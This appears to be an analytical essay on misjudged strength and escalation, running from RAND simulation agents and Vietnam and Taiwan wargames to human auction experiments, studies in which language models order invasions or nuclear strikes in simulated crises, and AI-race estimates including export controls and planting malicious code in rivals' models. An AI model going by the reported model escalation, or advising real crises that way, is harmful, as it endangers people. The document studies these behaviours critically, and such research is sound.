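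The prototype used hundreds of if-then rules. One model of the Soviet side, Ivan K, had a rule that judged how a nuclear war in Europe was going from progress on the ground and the ratio of Soviet to NATO nuclear forces there. Soviet goals counted as met only if Soviet forces had reached their objectives on the ground and the ratio was at least 2.0. A ratio of 1.0 or less counted as losses, and 0.65 or less as serious losses.

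Suppose the Soviet side has reached its objectives on the ground and has 900 nuclear weapons to NATO's 1,000. The ratio is 0.9, which the rule classifies as losses. If faulty damage reports put NATO's remaining weapons at 450, the ratio becomes 2.0 and the rule classifies the same situation as complete success. The model then applies other rules about prospects and risks before deciding, so the mistake could lead it to press its advantage or to stop and consolidate.

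Before adopting a plan, an agent could test it by simulating the rest of the war. Davis and Stan wanted the Soviet model to estimate what share of the enemy's forces would survive an escalation and still be in contact with their commanders. The simulated enemy would then retaliate with those forces. This estimate is the clearest place in the design where an error about remaining strength could cause escalation, because a model that underestimated the surviving forces would also underestimate the retaliation.

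In practice, such errors were unusual in the prototype. Each test began from a copy of the full record, and by default the simulated opponent knew everything that had happened so far. An analyst who wanted a mistake had to write it in as an exception. Davis and colleagues gave the example of Soviet leaders expecting the United States to miss a secret dispersal of submarines and bombers during 12 hours of very bad weather. They judged that modeling such gaps in knowledge in general would be extremely difficult. The agents could also use mistaken assumptions about combat, but the analysts kept nearly all of their combat assumptions the same as the Force Agent's. Without a written exception, an agent was more likely to misjudge how its rival would behave than how much strength the rival had left.

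Davis and Stan worked through one Soviet decision by hand. The Soviet Union has invaded Southwest Asia and its forces are doing adequately, but American troops are fighting back and NATO is mobilising in Europe. Both events break the limits of the Soviet plan, so the model, Ivan K, reviews it. The model evaluates a conventional invasion of West Germany by comparing the forces on each side and testing the attack. If the test predicts failure, it may consider using nuclear weapons. If a test predicts that those would fail too, it turns to bargaining. In this example, the enemy's actions trigger the review, and estimates of strength matter only when the model compares its options.

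Those estimates matter less if a side escalates mainly to send a message. *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Glaser and Davis, 1983) distinguished escalating for direct military benefit from escalating to bargain. A state that fires one nuclear weapon to show resolve needs to judge the enemy's will more than its stockpile.

The rules had little evidence behind them. There had been few superpower crises and no superpower war, so RAND had no experts who could supply tested rules. Its analysts wrote several versions of each government to represent their uncertainty, and hoped that the models would usually do as well as human control teams. Davis (1989), who led the project, thought the approach had revolutionary potential. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents in the RAND Strategy Assessment*, he wrote that most combat simulations buried each side's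 strategy in their databases, while his let analysts change it. Being able to read and change a rule is an advantage, but it does not make the rule accurate.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The Sigma games of the 1960s relied on human judgement instead. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran them to explore the war in Vietnam, with American officials playing both sides. In Sigma II-64, played at the Pentagon in September 1964, American pressure failed to stop the Communists. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

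A central question in the game was how much bombing North Vietnam could absorb. H. R. McMaster, a historian and army officer, recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that bombing had little effect because the North's economy was mainly agricultural. The American side was drawn into sending a large ground force.

An attacker can destroy most of a supply system without stopping the supplies that matter. Suppose the forces in the South need 15 tons a day from the North, and the roads can carry 200. Bombing that cuts the roads' capacity by 90 percent still lets 20 tons a day through. A report of the damage would suggest that the enemy was close to collapse, even though it could still supply its troops in full.

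Nobody running the Sigma games had a true figure for North Vietnam's endurance. The control team used its own judgement instead, and Americans playing the North decided how much punishment its leaders would accept. If all the participants had shared the same wrong belief about North Vietnam, the games could not have exposed it.

The result proved broadly right, since the North was still fighting when the sustained bombing ended in 1968. But the officials who favoured bombing in 1964 had some reason to doubt the game, because it rested on their colleagues' opinions, which they could dispute.

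### Games that begin with depleted forces

Davis and Stan, like Lytwyn, wanted games to open in a situation that pushes players towards conflict, because it is very hard to start a war when players take the game seriously. One way is to begin in the middle of a war, after both sides have lost much of their strength.

*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, ran it in October 2025 with 15 participants. The game began three weeks into a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030. China had about 20,000 troops ashore and had disabled an American aircraft carrier. American strikes had hit Chinese missile systems, air defences and fuel depots. In some categories the United States had less than 40 percent of the munitions and fuel it needed. China had already dropped its pledge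 not to use nuclear weapons first, and American forces were one step below their highest level of alert.

In the fourth and final turn, the American team had almost run out of precision weapons and jet fuel, and it used nuclear weapons against Chinese air bases, including some on the mainland. Keay and Peters inferred that there may be a "capability-collapse threshold", a point at which a state running out of conventional strength begins to see nuclear weapons as a substitute.

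The American team gave its shortages as the main reason for the strike, so the game is some evidence that such a threshold could exist. The game cannot show how likely a state is to reach that threshold, because the designers decided in advance how much each side lost in the first three weeks. They also decided that deterrence would fail, that the United States would intervene and that both sides would already be preparing for nuclear war.

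The shortages mainly affected one side. The Chinese team was winning with conventional weapons, thought time favored it and never seriously considered using nuclear weapons first. Keay and Peters ask whether it would have done so under the same pressure. Another reason for caution is that Heritage ran the exercise to identify gaps in American military capability, and it concluded that the United States could face severe shortages of precision weapons. Those shortages existed when the game began, though the players made them worse.

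Azure Dragon also did not mainly test what happens when a team misjudges its rival's strength. The control team gave both sides a situation report each turn, and Keay and Peters mention no deliberate errors in these reports. The American team acted because it knew its own strength was running out, not because it had misjudged China's.

Keay and Peters plan to use the results in simulations with language models, replaying the scenario thousands of times. This could show how much the outcome varies. But if every run begins with the same shortages, the simulations will not show whether a real war would produce those shortages by its third week.

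## How do people and language models behave in conflict games when strength is uncertain?

Fifteen people took part in Azure Dragon, and another fifteen might have chosen differently. Experimenters can run a simpler game many times, change one feature and compare the results. To test whether misjudging a rival's strength causes escalation, they would randomly assign players to receive either an accurate or a wrong report of that strength. Researchers have come close to this test, but most have measured or varied something else, such as the players' confidence, the description of the opponent or the time left to win.

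### Overconfidence and attack

Blainey blamed optimism for many wars, and *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2006) looked for the same link in an experiment. About 200 volunteers each played the leader of a fictional country in a computer game, according to a New Scientist report reposted by Daily Kos. They also predicted their rank among all the players.

Players who went to war had predicted an average rank of about 60 for themselves, and those who avoided it about 75. Accurate predictions would average about 100 across the whole group, so players were generally too optimistic, and those who fought were more so. Greater skill does not seem to explain their confidence, because the players who expected to do best tended to do worst, though fighting may have lowered their rankings.

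Johnson and colleagues measured players' confidence but did not assign it, so they could not show that it caused the attacks. An aggressive person may both expect to win and enjoy attacking. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more, so part of the link between confidence and attacking could reflect some other difference between the sexes. Among players of the same sex, testosterone level did not predict how well they expected to do, although testosterone is an obvious candidate for that difference.

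Predicting one's rank is also different from estimating an enemy's forces. A player could know exactly how many troops the other side had and still expect to finish 60th because he thought highly of his own cunning. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Blainey's broad claim about optimism than for any claim about miscounting troops.

*Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 paper by Johnson and co-authors, says that overconfidence makes a state expect to lose less and gain more from war. In Fearon's bargaining model, A would then expect a higher chance of winning and smaller losses, and each change makes a deal harder to reach. But the paper also uses a computer model to argue that overconfidence can be an advantage in war, so the poor results of the confident volunteers may not hold in every kind of conflict.

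### Why a trailing bidder goes on

An auction can reproduce the logic of escalation. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had pairs of players compete for a prize of 100 points. Each click raised a player's bid to 5 points above the highest bid so far. When a round ended, both players paid what they had bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize. Only the player who was behind could end the round, by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds.

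Suppose a player has bid 95 points and the opponent leads with 100. The player loses 95 points by conceding, but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105, because the prize is worth 100. The opponent then faces the same choice, so the two can bid far more than the prize is worth.

The bidder does not need to be confident of winning. If g is the gap between the two bids, the trailing player has to add g + 5 points to take the lead. That pays, looking one step ahead, if the chance that the opponent will now give up is above

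(g + 5) / 100

With a gap of 5, the threshold is 10 percent whether the bids stand at 95 and 100 or at 495 and 500, because the player has already lost the earlier points. An attacker that fights for one more month hoping its rival will collapse makes the same calculation. A player who keeps overestimating the chance that the opponent will give up can keep bidding indefinitely.

The leader often raises too. If the player at 100 goes up to 105 before the opponent responds, the gap becomes 10 and the opponent needs a 15 percent chance to justify going on. Raising while ahead may therefore discourage a rival, but the leader spends 5 points he didn't have to.

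Ferraz and Houf wanted to separate what people believe about an opponent from how the opponent behaves. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain through an online research platform in February and March 2026. Of the 1,033 pairs, 362 consisted of two people and the rest of a person and an AI program. One program imitated typical human bidding. The other learned from the same human games but gave more weight to choices that had worked well.

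The instructions named the opponent, listed two equally likely opponents, or mentioned only "an opponent". Every statement was true, so nobody who was told the opponent was human met a machine. But the same opponent was described in several ways, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effects of the description and the opponent separately. Each pair played 30 rounds. When players had no description and faced a person, the median price was about 56 points.

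| What changed | Effect on the median price, in points |
|---|---|
| Told the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 |
| Told it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
| Told it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2, not clearly different from zero |
| Told it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3, not clearly different from zero |
| Actually faced either AI program | −9.3 |

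A description alone therefore moved the typical price by up to 15 points. People may have taken "trained to play optimally" as a sign of a stronger rival and so bid less, as bargaining theory would predict. Ferraz and Houf suggest that pushing such an opponent may have looked futile. But they asked players about their beliefs only after the last round, so we don't know what players believed while bidding. When asked, 61 percent of those who had been told for certain that they faced a human guessed that they had faced an AI.

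The descriptions also had little effect on the trailing bidder's decision. In an analysis that Ferraz and Houf had not planned in advance, telling people that the opponent might be human did not change how many bids they made from behind, but it made them raise more often when they already led. The trap explains how the price passes the value of the prize, but not why one description led to higher prices than another.

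The experiment did not vary strength. Players had no budget that could run out, so only an opponent's willingness to continue could. A player who finished with a negative total lost the bonus but owed nothing, so someone already far behind could bid recklessly without losing more money. Different descriptions ran in separate sessions, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

The auction also showed how rivals can stop escalating. In 15 percent of the human pairs, both players made a profit, sometimes by taking turns winning at low prices. Both players profited in only 5 percent of the pairs with an AI program. Ferraz and Houf attribute the difference to their programs, which had learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which ended with both players in profit.

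### Changing the stated odds of victory

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) varied the estimated probability of a quick victory, but he tested language models, not people. He told each model that it led a nuclear-armed power and had a plan for a military intervention. He then listed analysts' judgements, including the probability of a quick victory, which was at least 70 percent in some prompts and at most 30 percent in others. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how firmly it would order the invasion.

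Six other facts also took one of two values: public support, foreign condemnation, civilian deaths, military deaths, economic damage, and whether the opportunity would soon close. Chupilkin put each of the resulting 128 combinations into five scenarios and ran every version 100 times, which gave 64,000 answers. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

High odds of victory raised the score by about 23 points on average, and high public support raised it by about 26. Each of the four costs lowered it by 6 to 9 points. High odds of victory raised the score by 31 points when the public supported the war, but by only 15 when it did not. High military casualties lowered the score more when victory was likely (about 10 points) than when it was unlikely (about 5).

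Because everything else in the prompt stayed the same, the 23 points are the effect of the stated estimate. An official who gave this model inflated odds would have got a more warlike answer. Chupilkin then repeated one scenario, a war over a neighbour's alignment, with four more models:

| Model | Average score | Effect of high odds of victory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +24.9 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 |
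| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 |

The odds of victory had an average effect of under 2 points in the four other models, so Chupilkin's description of the results as "remarkably consistent" across models is hard to accept for that factor. GPT-4o almost always refused to invade, so its answers had little room to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became less willing to attack when victory was likely and 19 points more willing when the opportunity was about to close. A state that fears its rival's future strength would also be more willing to attack before an opportunity closed, but it would hardly prefer worse odds. Chupilkin suspects that the model struggled with the scenario.

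The study also cannot show what happens after a mistake, because no opponent responded to the invasion and the prompt gave no true probability to compare with the stated one. Chupilkin's two values for the stated probability differ by at least 40 percentage points, whereas in the earlier bargaining example, counting 250 weapons instead of 750 raised the attacker's estimate of its chances by 22 points. Newer models have long since replaced all five models tested.

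### From Rivera's simulations to Payne's games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation in which eight copies of one language model played against each other, each running a country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. Each simulation began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

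All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, often suddenly. The simulated countries tended to build up their arms in response to each other, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the model and the opening events, but not what a country knew about its rivals' forces. They warned that details of the prompts probably affected the results. Their work remains a starting point for later studies, but the models they tested are far behind current ones.

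Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models, though later versions have since overtaken them. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

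Each turn had three phases. In the reflect phase, a model assessed the situation, its own judgement and the opponent's credibility. In the forecast phase, it predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence and the risk of miscalculation. In the act phase, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, and explained how the action fitted its forecast. The program passed the text from each phase to the next, so a model had to commit to a forecast before choosing its move. Both sides moved at the same time.

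The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Returning to the original positions was 0, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

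Payne used this design to study intentions, though it could also have tested how models misjudge strength. Every turn, each model received figures for both sides' conventional and nuclear power. The display labeled the opponent's figures an intelligence assessment, but Payne describes no deliberate errors in them. The models instead had to predict what the opponent would do.

The models often misjudged how aggressively their opponents would act. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points on the ladder. Gemini overestimated it by 55 points, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. GPT-5.2 was also the most restrained model when it had no deadline, and Gemini was among the most aggressive. Jervis would expect a player that exaggerates its rival's hostility to escalate more, but three models are too few to establish that pattern.

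One game shows how misreading a rival can encourage a player to press on. On the second-to-last turn, Claude led GPT-5.2 by almost four points. Claude knew what forces GPT-5.2 had but misjudged its willingness to use them. It thought that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat showed weakening resolve, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won the game.

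### What a deadline changed

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline in the scenario, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won, but half of these games ended well before then. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median maximum escalation was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, which is between a threat against cities and a final warning before a strategic strike. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

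GPT-5.2's written reasoning in one of these games fits the change. It was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals and wrote that it had no later turn in which to recover. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but compared it with certain defeat, then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The American team in Azure Dragon faced a similar choice when it had nearly run out of conventional weapons.

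Payne acknowledges that he could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One told both leaders that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another warned that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". A fair test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

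The sample is small too. GPT-5.2's median of 175 comes from six results, two of them from the one game it played against itself. Claude's median was around 850 in both conditions, so a deadline did not affect every model the same way.

Payne came closest to giving players a false estimate in the scenario about an imminent attack. Both leaders received intelligence that the other side planned a first strike, whether or not it did. This intelligence concerned the rival's intentions and the advantage of striking first, not how many weapons the rival had. In one game, Gemini launched all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, arguing that its chance to strike first was disappearing. Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, began by returning to its original positions because the intelligence might be wrong.

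### The accident rule

Payne also introduced accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, from an announcement upwards, the program could replace it with one up to three steps higher on the ladder. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The program told the model about the accident but showed its opponent only the more extreme action.

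GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. In one game it had chosen the final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it had chosen a series of tactical strikes, and the program moved it up the full three steps. The median of 900 therefore includes some escalation that GPT-5.2 did not choose. Based on the ranges Payne gives for each scenario, replacing the two accidents with the chosen actions would reduce the median to about 790, which is still a large rise from 175.

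The rule also explains why accidents were so common. Payne counted 268 nuclear actions that were followed by another turn, or about 13 a game. If each action has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 13 actions is 75 percent. If each has a 15 percent chance, it is 88 percent. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. This frequency depends on the probabilities Payne chose and how often the models chose nuclear actions, so it does not indicate how often real accidents happen.

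An accident looks like a deliberate choice, so the opponent misreads the leader's intentions. To measure the effect of that misreading, Payne would have needed to compare games in which the opponent learned that the action was an accident with games in which it did not.

### What the critics dispute

Payne reported that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) argued that such games provide data about language models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, which is absent when no people play.

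They also suggested that the language models escalated because they learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments add to the imbalance by publicly exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Models can't learn from the doubts that officials express in private.

This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game yet behaved very differently when the scenario changed. Payne hypothesized that training on human ratings had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure was high. He could not confirm this because OpenAI does not publish the details of that training.

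In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a reply published in the same magazine in September, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore argued that the game itself might cause the escalation. They had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. When Red had more tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both war and demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game became nuclear.

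This is the only one of these studies in which the designers made one side stronger and looked for a change in escalation. They found none, but they changed the real balance of strength rather than one side's belief about it. They also ran each version only a few times, so they could easily have missed an effect. Even if Red's new weapons had raised the chance of war to 50 percent, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three runs all ended peacefully.

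Payne's rules give some support to their suspicion about objectives. Territory usually went to the side that escalated further, so conceding was a losing move in most circumstances. No model chose any of the eight actions below zero on the ladder, all of which involved giving something up. Payne wondered whether training had made the models unable to concede, but the scoring may be enough to explain why they never did.

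League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, and either difference could explain the results. They proposed a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players receive an objective or set their own, and whether they have a list of moves.

They argue that games between language models are worth studying because governments may soon use such models to advise on real crises. But they warn that running one model a thousand times measures its tendencies precisely without correcting them. The same warning applies to Keay and Peters's plan to replay Azure Dragon thousands of times. A model's choices may also depend too little on the situation in the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. A model that repeats history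 this way would not respond to a report of the enemy's strength, whether right or wrong.

### Separating the estimate from the strength

These experiments provide less evidence about misjudged strength than their topics suggest. Confident people are more likely to attack, but it is not clear that confidence is the cause. One small language model became much more willing to invade when told it would probably win, but this had little or no consistent effect on four other models. The remaining studies show that a description, a deadline or an objective can change how far players escalate even when no one has misjudged anyone's strength.

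None of them compared players who had a correct count of a rival's forces with players who had a wrong one. The game in which Red has 900 units and Blue's report lists 500 could be turned into such a test with four versions:

| | Blue's report says 500 | Blue's report says 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Red has 500 | Correct | Overestimate |
| Red has 900 | Underestimate | Correct |

The two versions in a row have the same enemy, so comparing them shows the effect of the report. The two in a column have the same report, so comparing them shows the effect of the enemy's real strength, including on how quickly Blue learns from its losses. Ferraz and Houf used similar logic when they varied an opponent's description and behaviour independently.

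Giving the false reports to human players raises an ethical problem, which Ferraz and Houf avoided by not lying. An experimenter could honestly tell every Blue team that its report may be wrong by 400 units in either direction, and let chance decide which teams get a low figure. These errors would average out across the teams, so they would not be misestimation in the strict sense, but each team would still act on its own wrong number. A consistent error, such as crews always claiming double, would be harder to study honestly, because players who knew about it could correct for it. This is easier with language models, and Rivera and colleagues did not tell theirs that the countries were simulated.

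Behavioural experiments or tabletop exercises on AI races could use the same four versions, but researchers would first have to decide what to count in place of Red's units.

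## What would count as remaining strength in an AI race?

A race to build AI has no obvious counterpart to Red's 900 units. By analogy with war, a developer's remaining strength would be the AI it has now plus whatever it can build, buy or copy in time to affect the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Although the total is hard to work out, an analyst can still examine each part separately.

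| Ingredient | Wartime parallel | What happens with use |
|---|---|---|
| Usable computing power | Factory capacity | Each hour of chip time is gone, but the chips remain |
| Chips in stock or obtainable | Reserves and imports | They wear out or become outdated over several years |
| Energy | Fuel | It runs out unless the supply continues |
| Researchers | Trained crews | They gain skill, though they may leave |
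| Unreleased models | Hidden weapons | They survive use and are easy to copy, but lose their edge as rivals advance |
| Stolen or copied methods | Captured plans | Both sides now have them |
| Time to catch up | Time to rebuild | It depends on all the other ingredients |

Wartime accounting works fairly well for computing power. A government can start with the chips a rival had, add those the rival has since bought, made, rented or smuggled, and subtract those it has retired or lost access to. The same accounting can cover energy, since a data centre without electricity can't be used, like a missile launcher sealed in a tunnel.

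Models and methods, unlike missiles, can be used again. A developer can run the same model as often as its chips allow. If a rival's spy copies an American model, the American developer still has it, so the rival gains strength without the developer losing any.

Some strength also grows with use. Researchers learn from their experiments, and developers increasingly use AI to help build the next AI. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead could widen quickly once one developer has automated AI research.

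The ingredients also multiply each other's effects. Suppose a rival has 100,000 chips and methods that get four times as much out of each chip as older methods did. It can do the work of 400,000 chips running the older methods. An analyst who thinks it has 50,000 chips and methods only twice as good as the older ones will estimate the equivalent of 100,000. Because the analyst halves both numbers, the estimate is a quarter of the true figure.

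Counting chips alone can therefore mislead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives two reasons for the small gap. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so even a large advantage in computing power gives a lead of only a few steps. Chinese laboratories also save effort by following American ones. They read published research, adopt proven techniques, and use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Spying and smuggled chips may also help.

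ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. If that is right, part of their strength depends on American developers continuing to advance and to release what they build, whereas few armies depend so heavily on what their enemy produces.

### Why the error points the other way

In a war of attrition, a state that underestimates its enemy may fight on because it thinks the war is almost over. In a race, the rival is usually getting stronger, and overestimating its strength or speed may be the more dangerous mistake.

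Suppose a developer is ten months ahead and needs six months to test its next model for safety. It can finish the tests and still release first. But if it believes its lead is only four months, it will expect its rival to overtake it unless it cuts at least two months of testing.

*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A low estimate of that lead therefore leaves less room for caution. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks many Americans overrate China because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

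But an accurate estimate of a rival's strength can also encourage haste. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to the gap measured in tests, and concluded that "every month counts".

Overestimating a rival can also encourage preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop the rival from becoming stronger. In Fearon's model of shifting power, such a mistake could push a declining state into attacking. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. But Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an adversary might act on the fear of such an advantage even if it was technically impossible.

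| | War of attrition | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating the rival | Fighting on, refusing terms | Complacency, or sabotage that seems likely to finish the rival |
| Overestimating the rival | Settling early, or striking first out of fear | Haste, or preventive action |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. For example, a developer that thinks it is hopelessly behind may give up instead of hurrying. Researchers can examine this possibility with formal models of races.

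### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice raced against a rival that was doing much less than Americans feared. The physicists who pressed for an American atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler, with some reason, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. The American programme went on to cost 0.4 percent of national income in its peak year.

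*Are you really in a race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though that is a guess about what would have happened without the Manhattan Project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* also calls the race mistaken, but judges that the scientists were right to press for it in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. By Jervis's two standards, their belief was wrong but reasonable.

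In the late 1950s American experts feared a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. The Air Force and the CIA predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred by 1960 or 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the United States had rushed to build its own missiles, perhaps five years sooner than it otherwise would have, according to the forum post.

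Fear of a German bomb led to preventive attacks as well as haste. In 1943 Allied commandos and bombers attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists needed for their reactor experiments, although Germany had decided against a crash programme the year before. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so these attacks did not start a war. The mistaken belief in a missile gap led to haste but not to an attack on the Soviet Union, and correcting it was also risky. In October 1961 an American official revealed in a speech that the United States knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. The forum post argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, and links it to the largest nuclear test in history and to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The test came nine days after the speech, so the Soviets must already have been preparing the bomb.

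Both accounts draw on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the missile problem at RAND and regretted it, and the races selected for both turned out to be mistaken. Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union. One estimate was that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949, four years after the war, with the help of secrets stolen from the American project.

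In both races the rival could have made a greater effort and chose not to, so Americans misjudged its intentions as well as its capabilities. In an AI race, an analyst could correctly measure the gap between Chinese and American models and still misjudge whether China is trying to close it as fast as it can. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

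### What a rival keeps after export controls or sabotage

The closest match to the wartime error arises when a government tries to weaken a rival and then has to judge what the rival has left. The United States uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. It can count the sales it has blocked, but that count does not show how much computing power Chinese developers still have.

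Suppose a rival uses 1,000 units of computing power and rents 400 of them abroad. A government issues rules that end those contracts and concludes that the rival has 600 units left. Over the next six months, the rival rents 150 units through other companies and installs 150 units of domestic chips. It now has 900 units, a loss of 10 percent rather than 40 percent. If the government still believed the rival had only 600, it might impose harsher controls or try sabotage in the hope of forcing the rival out of the race, much as a government at war might fight for one more month because it believes the enemy is close to defeat.

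The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the autumn of 2026. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly delayed new models, and data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. American companies had also strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware thought these measures could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to about nine months, up from three to six.

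The spare capacity is good evidence that Chinese customers had lost access to those chips, but weaker evidence about what they could still do. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and developers keep the models and methods they already have. A rival may also be able to restore a blocked rental contract, just as it may be able to reopen sealed tunnels like Iran's.

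A wider gap would not show how much damage the controls had done either, because a rival can fall further behind without losing any strength. In late November, the best Western model scored 65 on one index of general ability and the best Chinese model scored 47. But Western developers had recently made a large advance, and the index's publisher had changed its method in ways that slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

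The effects of sabotage would be even harder to assess. A missile can destroy a data centre and its chips, but the developer may have a copy of its model elsewhere, and its researchers still know how to train another. Delaney adds that developers might move into hardened underground sites or spread training across several locations. But a saboteur might also make a rival afraid to use a model that still works by hiding malicious code in it, or by only claiming to have done so. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could also enter a confrontation believing itself stronger than it is because an enemy has secretly compromised its systems.

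### How well outsiders can measure the gap

Most public estimates compare the scores of models that anyone can test, and ask how long ago the leading models scored the same.

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on a general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
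| AISI | Leading open-weight models on cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a range of tests | About 8 months |

Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An open-weight model is a model anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the second and third rows are only a rough guide to China's position.

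Even for a single model, the measured lag behind the frontier depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which had not been at the frontier. CAISI's wider set of tests put it eight months behind the frontier.

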